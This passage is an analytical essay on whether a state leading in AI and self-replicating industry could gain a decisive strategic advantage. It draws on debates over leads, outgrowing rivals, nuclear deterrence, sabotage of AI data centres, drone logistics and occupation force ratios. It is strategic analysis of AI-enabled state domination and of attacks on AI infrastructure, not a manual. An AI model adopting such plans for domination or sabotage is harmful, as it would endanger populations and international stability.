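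In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (public by January 2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of his original argument about decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He had noticed the mistake a few months after publishing the original. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 a year, so the project is three years ahead. If the rival's pace rises tenfold, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

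He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. When each project relies on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the leader is still three seconds ahead at full speed. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead while everything speeds up tenfold is then almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

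Kokotajlo still thinks that the lead a country needs gets shorter as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He is no longer confident that anyone could keep such a lead, though he thinks a company that starts with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research probably could. One reader asked whether military superiority depends on how many ideas ahead a country is, rather than how many years, in which case the shorter lead might not matter. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". Even if the reader is right, a three-year lead at today's pace contains far fewer ideas than a thirty-year one, and research that everyone shares doesn't make up the difference.

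Kokotajlo started from a picture of a sped-up Industrial Revolution supplied by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano was sceptical about companies gaining such an advantage. But in a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, he readily grants that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expects this to take less time as growth accelerates. This concession applies here because the first mover in this scenario is a state.

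The correction affects factories differently from ideas. Ideas can leak to other countries, but the first mover keeps the nodes it has built even if research speeds up elsewhere. However, *L* is the time between the first country's start and the second's, and shared progress shortens it. Suppose a country is one year ahead in AI at today's pace, mainly because it puts public research to use sooner, and AI progress then becomes ten times as fast everywhere. The second country is ready about five weeks after the first. If factories double once a year, a five-week head start gives the first country 7 per cent more output. To turn a small lead in AI into a large lead in production, a first mover has to keep its AI progress to itself or build factories that double in weeks.

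### Outgrowing the world without a war

A state might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which deliberately leaves military intervention out. Under ordinary exponential growth, relative sizes never change: if the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger economy pulls away. Davidson uses the equation

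$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - k\,Y_0\,t}$$

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting output and *k* is a constant. Output shoots up as *t* approaches 1/(*kY*<sub>0</sub>), and a larger economy gets there sooner. Take *k* = 1 and two trading blocs with 0.6 and 0.4 of world output. The larger starts at 1.5 times the size of the smaller. At *t* = 1.5 it is 6 times as large, and at *t* = 1.65 about 50 times. Its lead in time does not change at all, since the smaller bloc reaches every level of output 0.83 units of time later. This is the case of Kokotajlo's two cars without the wind.

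Davidson uses blocs because countries that trade with each other grow together. If everyone else can trade, the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson says that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. That figure works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now about one to three, rises eightfold, since a 25 per cent share cannot itself rise eightfold.

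No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would do economic damage. But if every country's output fell to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could threaten to end trade in order to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead, or it could separate its economy from the others gradually. This example assumes that output would fall by the same proportion everywhere, but a country that lost access to ASML's lithography machines might suffer much more than one that kept it. For an industry that has to copy itself, being able to make every necessary part can matter more than size.

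The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, the spread of inventions to other countries. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

The profit motive would increase diffusion. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so competing American AI companies would earn a great deal by telling, say, German workers how to build better robots in German plants. The first robots able to build more robots, and their successors, might then be mostly abroad. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid very profitable sales and accept a smaller economy for a time. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could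 probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. Davidson thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends its current export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A winning bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and that if the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

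Once the leader reached the limits of its technology and stopped growing, the others would eventually catch up. Davidson therefore suggests that the leader could use its temporary lead to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would make its share permanent. The others might see this coming, and he leaves open whether the leader could take more than its proportionate share.

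### Copying, suppliers and catching up

Kokotajlo thinks blocking diffusion would be easier than this, and he debated it with Davidson in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He wrote that if a country with superintelligence makes progress at a hundred times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere will still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it will be obsolete. Spying would also get harder once AI systems had replaced the people who knew the secrets.

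Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. Kokotajlo had been assuming that only one side has superintelligence, while Davidson had been assuming that the others have systems nearly as good or buy access to the best ones. Kokotajlo agreed that under Davidson's assumption, copying would speed up almost as much as invention. But he doubts that rivals would catch up in time, citing *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which an AI project six months behind does research at roughly a hundredth of the leader's speed. He calls the scenario his "extremely unconfident best guess", so it shows what his view implies but isn't independent evidence for it.

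The two also disagree about timing. Davidson expects the burst of progress in AI software to fade. A country that was six months behind would then have nearly equal AI, with perhaps many years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would have more than half of the world's useful physical capital before anyone catches up.

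Suppose a country begins with a quarter of that capital, and the rest of the world does not grow for six months. To reach half of the world total in that time, the country must triple its capital. That takes about 1.6 doublings, so its capital must double in less than four months. If it doubles once a year instead, the country's share rises from 25 per cent to only about 32 per cent. A country that begins with 5 per cent must double its capital every six weeks to reach half. Kokotajlo argues that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow everyone else with a six-month lead, provided there was no war or embargo. Davidson agrees that this would follow if industry grew fast enough, but he is less confident that it would grow that fast.

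He applies a similar test to a single company. If it owned $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before others matched its AI, it would need to double its capital every month to pass the $400 trillion or so in the rest of the world. Later in the discussion he settled on $250 billion, a lead of about six months and robots that double monthly, with growth speeding up over time, and he still bet against the company. Without that acceleration, $250 billion would become $16 trillion, or 4 per cent of what everyone else has.

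Suppliers might slow the leader down further. Davidson argued that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the next country. Kokotajlo thought the leader could hack ASML, buy it, or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since companies like this keep their most valuable knowledge on offline computers and in people's heads. Going to ASML's suppliers would not be quick either, because ASML built its plants from many years of their output. He conceded that ASML could not wait if the leader could sabotage everyone else's AI for years, and he called this probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument. A leader that did this would no longer be trying to outgrow the world peacefully.

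### From wealth to control

Even Kokotajlo says that the others will catch up unless the leader at some point uses its economic advantage to gain control of territory on Earth or take resources in space. Until then, foreign governments can tax the factories on their soil and sell the ore the leader needs. He compares this with European colonial trade, in which peaceful business and foreign-owned factories often came before political control. But European powers had armies and fleets there, and none of the peoples they colonised had nuclear weapons.

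Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised the nuclear objection in a message that Davidson posted in the same discussion. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose "complete domination" on either. Before nuclear weapons, a richer state could usually build a larger army and coerce a poorer one, but a poorer state with a second-strike capability can deter such coercion. Ten extra doublings would give a first mover the same 1,000-to-one ratio, so outgrowing a rival even by that much does not force it to obey.

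Davidson accepted that he should have addressed this. He replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead that could at some point remove the rival's ability to retaliate. That may be so, but peaceful outgrowing would then depend on defeating nuclear deterrence, just as a war of conquest would. Without defeating it, a state could become far richer than its nuclear-armed rivals but would not have a decisive strategic advantage over them.

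Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, have since made the same case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. But they also think very rapid AI progress could leave a state vulnerable until it adapts its forces, according to a summary by their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. Fast growth would therefore help the first mover most if its rivals reacted slowly.

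### Growth in secret

Industrial growth helps defenders as well as attackers. If two countries have the same kind of industry and start at about the same time, both can build interceptors, drones and shelters, and neither gains an advantage just because its industry keeps doubling. Wars between well-prepared states have often favoured the defender. On this view, an industrial explosion would enlarge both sides' forces without much changing the balance between them.

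The usual reply is that the two sides may not start together. A government that grows its industry in secret, or that cares less about the social upheaval, could begin while others hesitate. Suppose its rivals notice after a time *C* and need a further time *R* to agree on a response and get their own networks going. They are then behind by a factor of

$$2^{(C+R)/T}$$

Rivals that take six months to notice and a year to respond would be behind by a factor of 2.8 if the first mover's industry doubled every year. An alliance of several countries could make up that gap by pooling its resources. If the first mover's industry doubled every month, the gap would be a factor of about 260,000.

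In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud suggests that a state that knows its technology or resources are somewhat inferior might begin its build-up early and in secret. When its enemies found out, it might feel compelled to use its advantage before losing it. The weaker side may therefore be the most tempted to build in secret. Gubrud doubts that any country would get far ahead, partly because being early is expensive, so even countries that cannot afford a crash programme may reach the technology soon after those that can.

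### Pressure to strike first

Gubrud worries more about several countries getting the technology at about the same time. He draws on Cold War theory, in which an arms race is unstable if a side can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if the side that moves first is likely to win. Self-replicating production makes both kinds of instability more likely. With each generation of replicators that a country falls behind, its forces shrink by about half relative to its rival's, and he thinks an imbalance of a few to one could be enough for a successful surprise attack. A superpower that saw a competitor catching up quickly might attack for that reason alone.

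The danger depends heavily on how fast the machines replicate. If assemblers copy themselves every fifteen minutes, a government that hesitates for an hour is behind by a factor of 16, whereas if factories double once a year, a month's delay leaves it about 6 per cent behind. Machine industry built with present technology would leave time for intelligence reports, parliamentary debate and negotiation.

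Missile defence also gives the rival a deadline. While the defence is incomplete, the rival can still threaten unacceptable damage, but each interceptor the first mover builds weakens that threat. A rival that expects the defence to work eventually has the most to gain from acting early, whether by attacking, issuing an ultimatum or demanding a treaty. It could also enlarge its arsenal, which would delay the loss of its deterrent without a war. The first mover can foresee these responses, which gives it a reason to hide its interceptors or strike first.

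Haste makes these decisions worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. AI advisers might help, but leaders would still have to trust their advice.

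Trade might restrain the rivals if they still needed each other. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* argues that countries able to make everything for themselves would have less reason to stay on good terms. In the scenario, this restraint weakens as closure rises, just as the stock of weapons can begin to grow quickly.

### Preventive sabotage

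If a rival expects to lose everything once the first mover is far enough ahead, it may try to stop the lead from forming. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that this is how great powers will treat superintelligence. A state that raced for it alone would face cyberattacks on its data centres and, if those failed, physical attacks on its computers and power supply. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of the proposal, gives the motive: a superintelligence under one state's control might give that state a "strategic monopoly on power". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

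In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that, if the United States were in the lead, there is about a 25 per cent chance that Chinese threats or attacks would slow AI development by six months or more. He multiplies three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

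On the first claim, Delaney thinks China would watch American progress closely, and that an explosion in AI capabilities would probably be slow enough to notice. But he thinks nuclear weapons would be very hard to neutralise even with superintelligence, which gives China less to fear. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

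On the second, he sees no obvious moment for China to act. The United States could add computing power in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. But ambiguity can also deter, and China could show where its limits were through a series of small attacks. China might see no need to attack if it expected to keep up by stealing or copying American models. An attack on American soil might also start a war, which nuclear-armed states have so far been very careful to avoid with one another.

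Delaney's third claim depends on whether sabotage would work. Most of the computers used for advanced AI are in a few places and would be fairly easy to damage. The United States could move them underground or spread the work over many sites, but this would be slow and expensive, and China might catch up in the meantime. He also thinks the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world.

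The 25 per cent does not imply a 75 per cent chance that the first mover keeps its lead, because Delaney's first claim could fail for other reasons. China might never have been far behind, for instance, leaving little lead to protect. The effect of a delay also depends on the doubling time. Cutting six months from the first mover's head start reduces its lead in output by a factor of 1.4 if its factories double once a year, and by a factor of 64 if they double once a month.

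The leader might remove the need for sabotage by pledging not to seek a decisive strategic advantage, or not to use it to overthrow other governments. Delaney doubts that any pledge would bind the leader once it had the advantage, since ordinary international pressure would no longer work. He mentions the possibility of building the limit into the AI itself, so that it refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to build a new AI without the same rule. This might be verifiable in principle, but the United States might not want to accept such a tight constraint.

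Open racing is partly self-defeating for the same reason. The more convincingly a government argues that the winner will dominate everyone, the more reason its rivals have to stop anyone from winning. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, discusses the related question of whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AI reaches general human ability or from the race itself. The two are hard to separate in the industrial scenario, because rivals would also gain the most from an attack during the uncertain period.

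### Whether rivals could see and stop the factories

Delaney writes about data centres, but factory nodes would be more numerous and more spread out, and little published work considers whether a rival could find and stop them. Humanity uses about 10<sup>13</sup> watts, so a network a hundredth the size of world industry would need about 10<sup>11</sup> watts, or the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors. Nobody could hide that from satellites. A network a tenth that size would also be visible, but in a large country it might look like ordinary industrial growth.

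Its purpose would be much harder to see. A plant that makes machine tools for other plants looks the same whether it serves a civilian boom or a future war. Inspectors inside the plant could estimate its closure by counting its workers and tracing where its parts come from, but a satellite could not. The clearest warning might come when output switched to interceptors and unmanned weapons, and by then the first mover would already have most of the industrial capacity it needed. Gubrud warns against dismissing arms control as unverifiable. He thinks governments with the will to cooperate could verify a promise not to produce huge numbers of weapons, or prepare the facilities for them, if each let the others monitor its territory.

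Finding the factories early gives rivals time to respond, but how much time depends on how fast the factories double. Growing from 1% of present world industry to parity with it takes between six and seven doublings. That is more than six years at one doubling a year, but only about six and a half months at one doubling a month. An alliance could build its own network in six years, but after six months it would probably still be debating how to interpret the satellite images.

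Stopping a dispersed network by force is harder than finding it, because what survives keeps growing. If an attack destroys a share *f* of the nodes, it sets the network back by

$$T\log_2\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Destroying half of the first mover's factories sets it back by one doubling time, and destroying 90 per cent sets it back by 3.3 doubling times. The 90 per cent loss is a delay of more than three years if the factories double yearly, but just over three months if they double monthly, in which case the attacker would have to keep repeating the attack.

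The formula assumes that all nodes are alike, but an attacker would look for the ones that are hardest to replace. Chip plants and large power stations are few, and a network that loses them and has no replacements cannot copy itself, however many machine shops it has left. Before closure is complete, an embargo on bearings or lithography machines could do similar damage without an attack. The first mover would try to stockpile these goods and learn to make them itself, so an embargo would work best early, when other governments are least sure that they need it.

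The first mover would also have nuclear weapons, so it would not need a missile defence to deter an attack on its factories. A rival that bombed them would risk nuclear retaliation against its own cities. The rival is therefore more likely to try deniable sabotage or an embargo than an open attack, unless it believes that the first mover is close to a working missile defence.

A first mover that grows without threatening anyone gives rivals the weakest grounds for any of this. But the spread of its technology then helps them keep up. The steps that would prevent that spread, such as withholding AI, closing markets and keeping new machines at home, are also the most likely to convince rivals that its growth is not peaceful.

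## Which problems of supply, manpower and occupation would fall away

The scenario's third premise is that a state with far more factories than its rivals can turn their output into control of other people's territory. States much stronger than their opponents have often failed to do this, or found that the gains did not justify the losses. Many of the difficulties come from relying on human soldiers. They take months to train and need other people to supply them, their deaths reduce support for the government at home, and many of them must stay behind as a garrison after a victory. A first mover with unmanned forces would avoid some of these difficulties. Machines would do less to reduce those caused by distance, weight and the behaviour of the defeated.

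### Soldiers and their supplies

War takes people away from farms and factories and puts them where they produce nothing and others have to support them, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. A large part of any modern army supports the rest. Of the well over 100,000 American troops in Iraq in early 2007, only about 60,000 were combat troops.

The best-known history of military supply is Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War* (2004, first published in 1977), which defines logistics as "the practical art of moving armies and keeping them supplied". According to Book and Sword's review, *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*, he argues that armies before the late nineteenth century could carry all the ammunition they needed. They had to find food for men and horses, but could usually do so locally as long as they kept moving. In the war of 1870–71, the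 Prussian army fired only 56 rounds per infantryman and 199 per gun, less than it had set out with.

By 1914 this had changed. Armies needed a constant flow of shells, spare parts and replacement guns, and later of fuel. The German armies that invaded France in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941 still took most of their food from the countryside, but they couldn't get artillery shells that way. They depended on railways and then on trucks for these supplies, and both got harder to keep running as the army advanced.

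The effect of distance is easy to calculate. If an army uses *W* tonnes of supplies a day at a distance *D* from its port or railhead, and each truck carries *q* tonnes and covers *v* kilometres a day, the number of trucks it needs is

$$n = \frac{2DW}{qv}$$

An army that uses 1,000 tonnes of supplies a day and is 200 kilometres from its port needs 400 five-tonne trucks if each covers 200 kilometres a day. At 1,000 kilometres it needs 2,000, not counting trucks that have broken down or that carry fuel for the others. Van Creveld attributes the German failure in North Africa in 1941 and 1942 largely to this problem. Everything for an invasion of Egypt had to travel along one coast road from Benghazi or Tripoli, and there weren't enough trucks or spare tyres.

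Historians dispute parts of this account. Geographical Imaginations' *War and distance* mentions a continuing debate about how armies before 1914 fed themselves. The historian John Lynn thinks leaving out naval warfare and the American experience probably distorts some of van Creveld's conclusions. That omission matters here because a first mover in North America would have to cross an ocean to reach most of its rivals.

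### What machines would change

The need for crews is the easiest constraint to remove. Training a pilot takes months or years, but once one AI system can fly an aircraft, copying it to a million aircraft takes little time. The number of weapons a state can use would then depend on its factories rather than on how many young people it can recruit. Machines also need no food, water, field hospitals or leave. *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO (Part Three)* (Kuzio, 2026) reports that ground drones in Ukraine already carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, because flying drones make the roads near the front too dangerous for people.

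Losses would become a production cost. If an industry makes *P* machines a month and the enemy destroys a share *λ* of the force each month, the force settles at the size where losses equal production:

$$N = \frac{P}{\lambda}$$

With 200,000 new machines a month and losses of 20 per cent a month, the state can keep a million machines in the field indefinitely. The same rule applies to an army of people, except that *P* then includes recruits, and a country that lost 200,000 soldiers a month would soon run out of either people or public support. The first mover could order attacks that no democratic government would order today. It might also be more willing to start a war.

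Factories near the front would mostly add flexibility. They could make whichever part had just broken, or change a design as soon as the enemy countered it. Building machines close to the fighting also shortens *D* for finished weapons, but the factories would still need materials. At today's ore grades, a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of ore, so the first mover would have to either capture a working mine nearby or ship in refined metal, which weighs about as much as the finished weapons.

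Factories built in captured territory might also grow too slowly to help the campaign under way. If factories double once a year, those built at the start of a three-month campaign will have grown by about 19 per cent when it ends, though they might matter for the next campaign. If factories double every month, they grow eightfold, and an army could expand its own supply base as it advanced. It would partly live off the land it crossed, as armies did before 1870, but would take ore and sunlight instead of grain. The factories would still be within reach of enemy missiles.

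### Germany in the Europe of 1910

Kokotajlo's essay about leads prompted an argument over whether the Germany of 1939 could conquer its neighbours if it were moved to the Europe of 1910. Its tanks and aircraft would be far ahead of theirs, so the case tests how far better weapons can make up for poor supply.

One reader of the essay expected the Germany of 1939 to lose its ability to make war almost at once, because it relied on trade and transport that did not exist in 1910, and tsarist Russia could not have sold it the goods that the Soviet Union supplied until 1941. A defender of the example agreed that the German economy would collapse, but thought the army would first conquer western Europe and then use the industry it found there. If that failed, the defender thought, Germany could reorganise its economy in a year or two and conquer the world afterwards.

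The first reader answered that Germany had too little fuel and munitions in reserve to finish the conquest, and that the industry of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of good enough quality to keep the tanks going. The reader thought Europe would fall as fast as the tanks arrived, but that they would run out of petrol on the way. The defender conceded that this might be right.

In this case, a bigger technological lead makes captured industry less useful. A German army in 1914 could eat captured French food, but a 1939 tank could not run on what a 1910 economy produced. Similarly, a first mover whose machines used parts nobody else could make would gain little from capturing its rival's stores, and would have to bring its own. High closure at home solves the other half of the German problem, but an army on another continent has only the closure of whatever it brought.

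The German example applies less to a first mover that can prepare. In the example, Germany loses its suppliers overnight, whereas the first mover could spend years stockpiling fuel and parts before it attacked. It would have to guess how long the war would last, and rivals might notice the stockpiles.

### The people behind each drone

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence on how many people an unmanned force needs. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, reports that Ukraine's forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. The National (2025) gives a similar rate, an average of 9,000 a day. Molloy's sources attribute about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to drones.

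The Ukrainian side of the work still takes many people. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) describes how Ukraine trains its operators. Recruits have 51 days of basic training, and prospective pilots then spend about five weeks learning to fly different types. Those who join the 1st Azov Corps train for another three or four weeks on a particular system, which brings their total to between 15 and 16 weeks. Just three of the volunteer organisations that teach these skills have trained more than 250,000 people since 2022. Russia plans to train 1.5 million operators by 2030. Many of the people Matlack and Gill interviewed estimated that the pilot accounts for up to 80 per cent of a mission's success. These estimates are impressions, and some come from manufacturers, who often train the pilots themselves.

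RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary by Richard Drake, puts the ratio at one operator per drone at best, and usually several. Older types of drone can need between 150 and 200 people each for sustained operations, counting maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. A million drones in use at once would need a million operators on every shift at the best of these ratios and up to 200 million people at the worst, which is more than half the population of the United States.

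Drake proposes letting one person supervise many drones, setting their objectives and approving attacks while software handles navigation and coordination. If one person could supervise a hundred, the million drones would need 10,000 supervisors at a time. Some of this is beginning to happen. Molloy describes drones that guide themselves over the last part of the flight, which Ukraine adopted because jamming kept cutting the link to the pilot. Other drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but they still need a pilot.

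Keeping drones effective takes even more continual work than flying them. Matlack and Gill say a system built today will be vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months. Drake quotes the analysts Justin Bronk and Jack Watling as saying that software, sensors and radios need updating every six to 12 weeks. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that most Ukrainian drone developers send technicians to the front to gather information and make upgrades. The drone school that Matlack and Gill describe in most detail tells its instructors to practise with experienced operators for two or three days every month so they don't fall behind.

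This evidence weighs heavily against a state that has automated its factories but not its army. It weighs much less against the full scenario, which assumes that the first mover's machines already run its whole industry. An AI that can do that could probably also fly a drone and change its radio, but it would still need fresh information from the battlefield. If the first mover had spent ten years quietly stockpiling drones, they would never have been tested against a real enemy's countermeasures, and it might find in the first weeks of war that many needed new parts. Its rival could not have prepared for weapons it had never seen, and the side with more factories could replace its failures faster.

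Small drones also "are not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems", Bronk, of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told Forces News. A war against a great power would also need long-range missiles, large aircraft and ships, which are harder for a young machine industry to make than a plastic quadcopter. Even the quadcopter depends on suppliers. According to the report that The National describes, NATO relies heavily on Chinese components for its drones, which would be a problem for a first mover whose rival was China.

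### How many people it takes to hold a country

After defeating an army, an occupier still has to control the country. The usual rule is that this takes 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, and the source usually cited is *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995). Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, argued that the number depends mainly on the size of the population, because most of the force protects and controls ordinary people so that they neither help the insurgents nor are harmed by them. Only a small part of the force goes out to fight.

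The figure of 20 per 1,000 people comes from two British campaigns. In Malaya in 1952, some 40,000 regular troops, 29,800 police and 41,300 special constables faced a population of 5.5 million. In Northern Ireland, about 32,000 soldiers and police faced 1.6 million people for more than 25 years. Quinlivan calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and says that enough troops are necessary for success but do not guarantee it. He also lists operations that used far fewer, such as the American police-type occupation of Germany, which had 2.2 constables per 1,000 people, about the same as the police ratio in the United States.

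Later studies put the figure both lower and higher. McGrath (2006), in *Boots on the Ground*, found an average of 10.8 soldiers per 1,000 people in a group of successful operations, or 13.3 with working local forces included, and concluded that 20 was too high a benchmark. But a sample of successes cannot show how many troops are too few, since failures might have had just as many. Kneece, in *Force Sizing For Stability Operations*, looked at 41 wars against insurgents, including lost ones. He found that a force of 16 per 1,000 gave a 50 per cent chance of success and 40 per 1,000 gave 75 per cent. On the same curve, 20 per 1,000 gives only about 55 per cent. His figures are higher partly because he counts only the people living where the fighting was, while most other studies use the population of the whole country. He also sets a low standard for success, which requires only that the insurgents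 did not win militarily.

For a country of 100 million people, the estimates give very different garrisons.

| Basis | Per 1,000 people | For 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, police-type occupation (Quinlivan) | 2.2 | 220,000 |
| Japan after 1945 (McGrath) | 4.9 | 490,000 |
| Average of successful operations, with local forces (McGrath) | 13.3 | 1.3 million |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland (Quinlivan) | 20 | 2 million |
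| 75 per cent chance of avoiding military defeat (Kneece) | 40 | 4 million |

Soldiers also need time at home, and Quinlivan calculated that troops on six-month tours get a year between tours only if no more than a third of the force is deployed at any time. A garrison of 2 million therefore requires an army of 6 million, several times the size of the active US military. China, with about 1.4 billion people, would require a garrison of 28 million, before allowing for rotation. Quinlivan concluded that many countries are too large for outsiders to stabilise.

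### Machines as a garrison

Machines would make these numbers affordable. They don't need tours or leave, and they can work at night. If each soldier is on duty for 56 hours a week, a force of 2 million has about 670,000 on duty at any moment. If machines spent a fifth of their time charging or under repair, about 830,000 would provide the same coverage. 80,000 Hours estimates that mass-produced robots would cost $10,000 each, which puts the total at a little over $8 billion. On the same assumptions, fewer than 12 million machines could replace a garrison of 28 million soldiers in China.

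A garrison supplies local knowledge and trust as well as hours on duty. Nearly two-thirds of the full-time force in Malaya were police and special constables, whom McGrath treats as local forces. They spoke the languages and could tell a stranger from a neighbour. A foreign machine can replace a foreign soldier at a checkpoint more easily than it can replace a constable whose cousin tells him who is hiding weapons. A modern AI could translate easily, but it would have trouble getting people to trust it.

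Surveillance might make up for some of this, since cameras and drones can watch far more people than any police force, but interpreting the footage is difficult. Suppose that 100,000 people in a country of 100 million, or one in 1,000, are active resisters, and that a system correctly identifies 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 99,000 resisters and 999,000 innocent people. If the garrison arrested everyone flagged, about ten of every 11 arrests would be mistakes, and nearly a million families would have a reason to join the resistance. Checking each case first would require a great deal of investigation, whether by people or by better machines. Machines would have some advantages over soldiers here, because they do not panic, take bribes or avenge a dead friend, and a government that wanted restraint could enforce it more evenly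 than any officer can.

A machine garrison would probably rely more on force than on goodwill, so it may need to be larger. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that armies fighting insurgents abroad need a higher density of troops when they coerce the population than when they try to win it over. The Dupuy Institute, a military research group, instead counts government troops per insurgent. In its 83 cases, governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. By that measure, a million machines would be enough against 100,000 resisters, unless the machines' behaviour increased the number of resisters to 500,000. Quinlivan would object to counting troops per insurgent at all, and quotes a British officer's history of Malaya that calls such ratios "a dangerous illusion".

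All these studies describe people controlling other people. Nobody has tried to hold a country with machines, so the required ratio of machines to inhabitants could be well below or well above 20 per 1,000.

### Winning without governing

Whether a first mover would need a garrison depends on its aim. Conquest means defeating the enemy's forces and taking its territory, and occupation means afterwards controlling the people who live there. A state can also destroy its enemy's ability to fight and then leave.

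Conquest is easiest to maintain when the defeated government surrenders and enforces the surrender itself. The garrison occupying Japan was so small partly because Japan still had a working police force and the resistance that American planners feared never came. Britain ruled India with about one Briton for every 2,000 Indians because Indians filled most of the army and the administration. A first mover that wanted this kind of surrender would have to leave its rival's government able to give orders and have them obeyed. That conflicts with the scenario's opening attack, in which destroying command systems may be one of the best ways to prevent retaliation.

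Conquerors have usually wanted the people as well as the land, since people paid taxes, grew food and worked in the mines. The owner of a self-replicating industry would need ore, energy and space, but not the population's labour. It could seize the mines and ports, guard them with machines and let the cities govern themselves, which might take a small fraction of the garrison in the table. If it only wanted to keep the rival disarmed, it could watch the power stations and large factories and destroy any that began to make weapons. This is not clearly better than occupation for the people living there. A conqueror that doesn't need their labour has one less selfish reason to keep them alive and reasonably content, and an army of machines has no soldiers who might refuse an order to kill civilians.

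Full world domination would require indefinite monitoring as well as fenced-off mines, because people left to themselves could secretly rebuild an industry or keep weapons that inspectors had missed.

The American war in Afghanistan shows that a state can win battles without getting what it wants. The same reader who doubted the German example pointed out that many of the weapons in Afghanistan in 2001 were left over from the war against the Soviet Union, which ended in 1989, so the invaders had something like the technological lead that Kokotajlo describes. They also had an enormous advantage in nearly everything else, but the invasion still ended in political defeat. The reader argued that one cannot judge a state's capability without saying what it is trying to do.

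The implications for machines are less clear. The United States wanted a friendly Afghan government that could survive on its own, and drones cannot produce one, however many there are. A state that wanted only to keep its enemies out of power might have succeeded. On Kneece's figures, troop density in Afghanistan also stayed far below Iraq's peak of about 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. Part of the failure may therefore have come from a shortage of soldiers, which machines would remove, but the case does not show how large a part.

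### What the machines would still need

A machine garrison needs electricity instead of food. If 2 million machines draw an average of 500 watts each, they need a gigawatt in total, about the output of one large reactor. An industrial state could easily generate that much, but it would have to deliver the power to thousands of towns at once, over lines that the inhabitants could cut. Solar panels and batteries at each post would help, but they would need guarding too. In a moving army, heavy vehicles and aircraft would still burn fuel faster than truck-mounted solar panels could replace the energy, so the formula for trucks would still apply to most of what they use.

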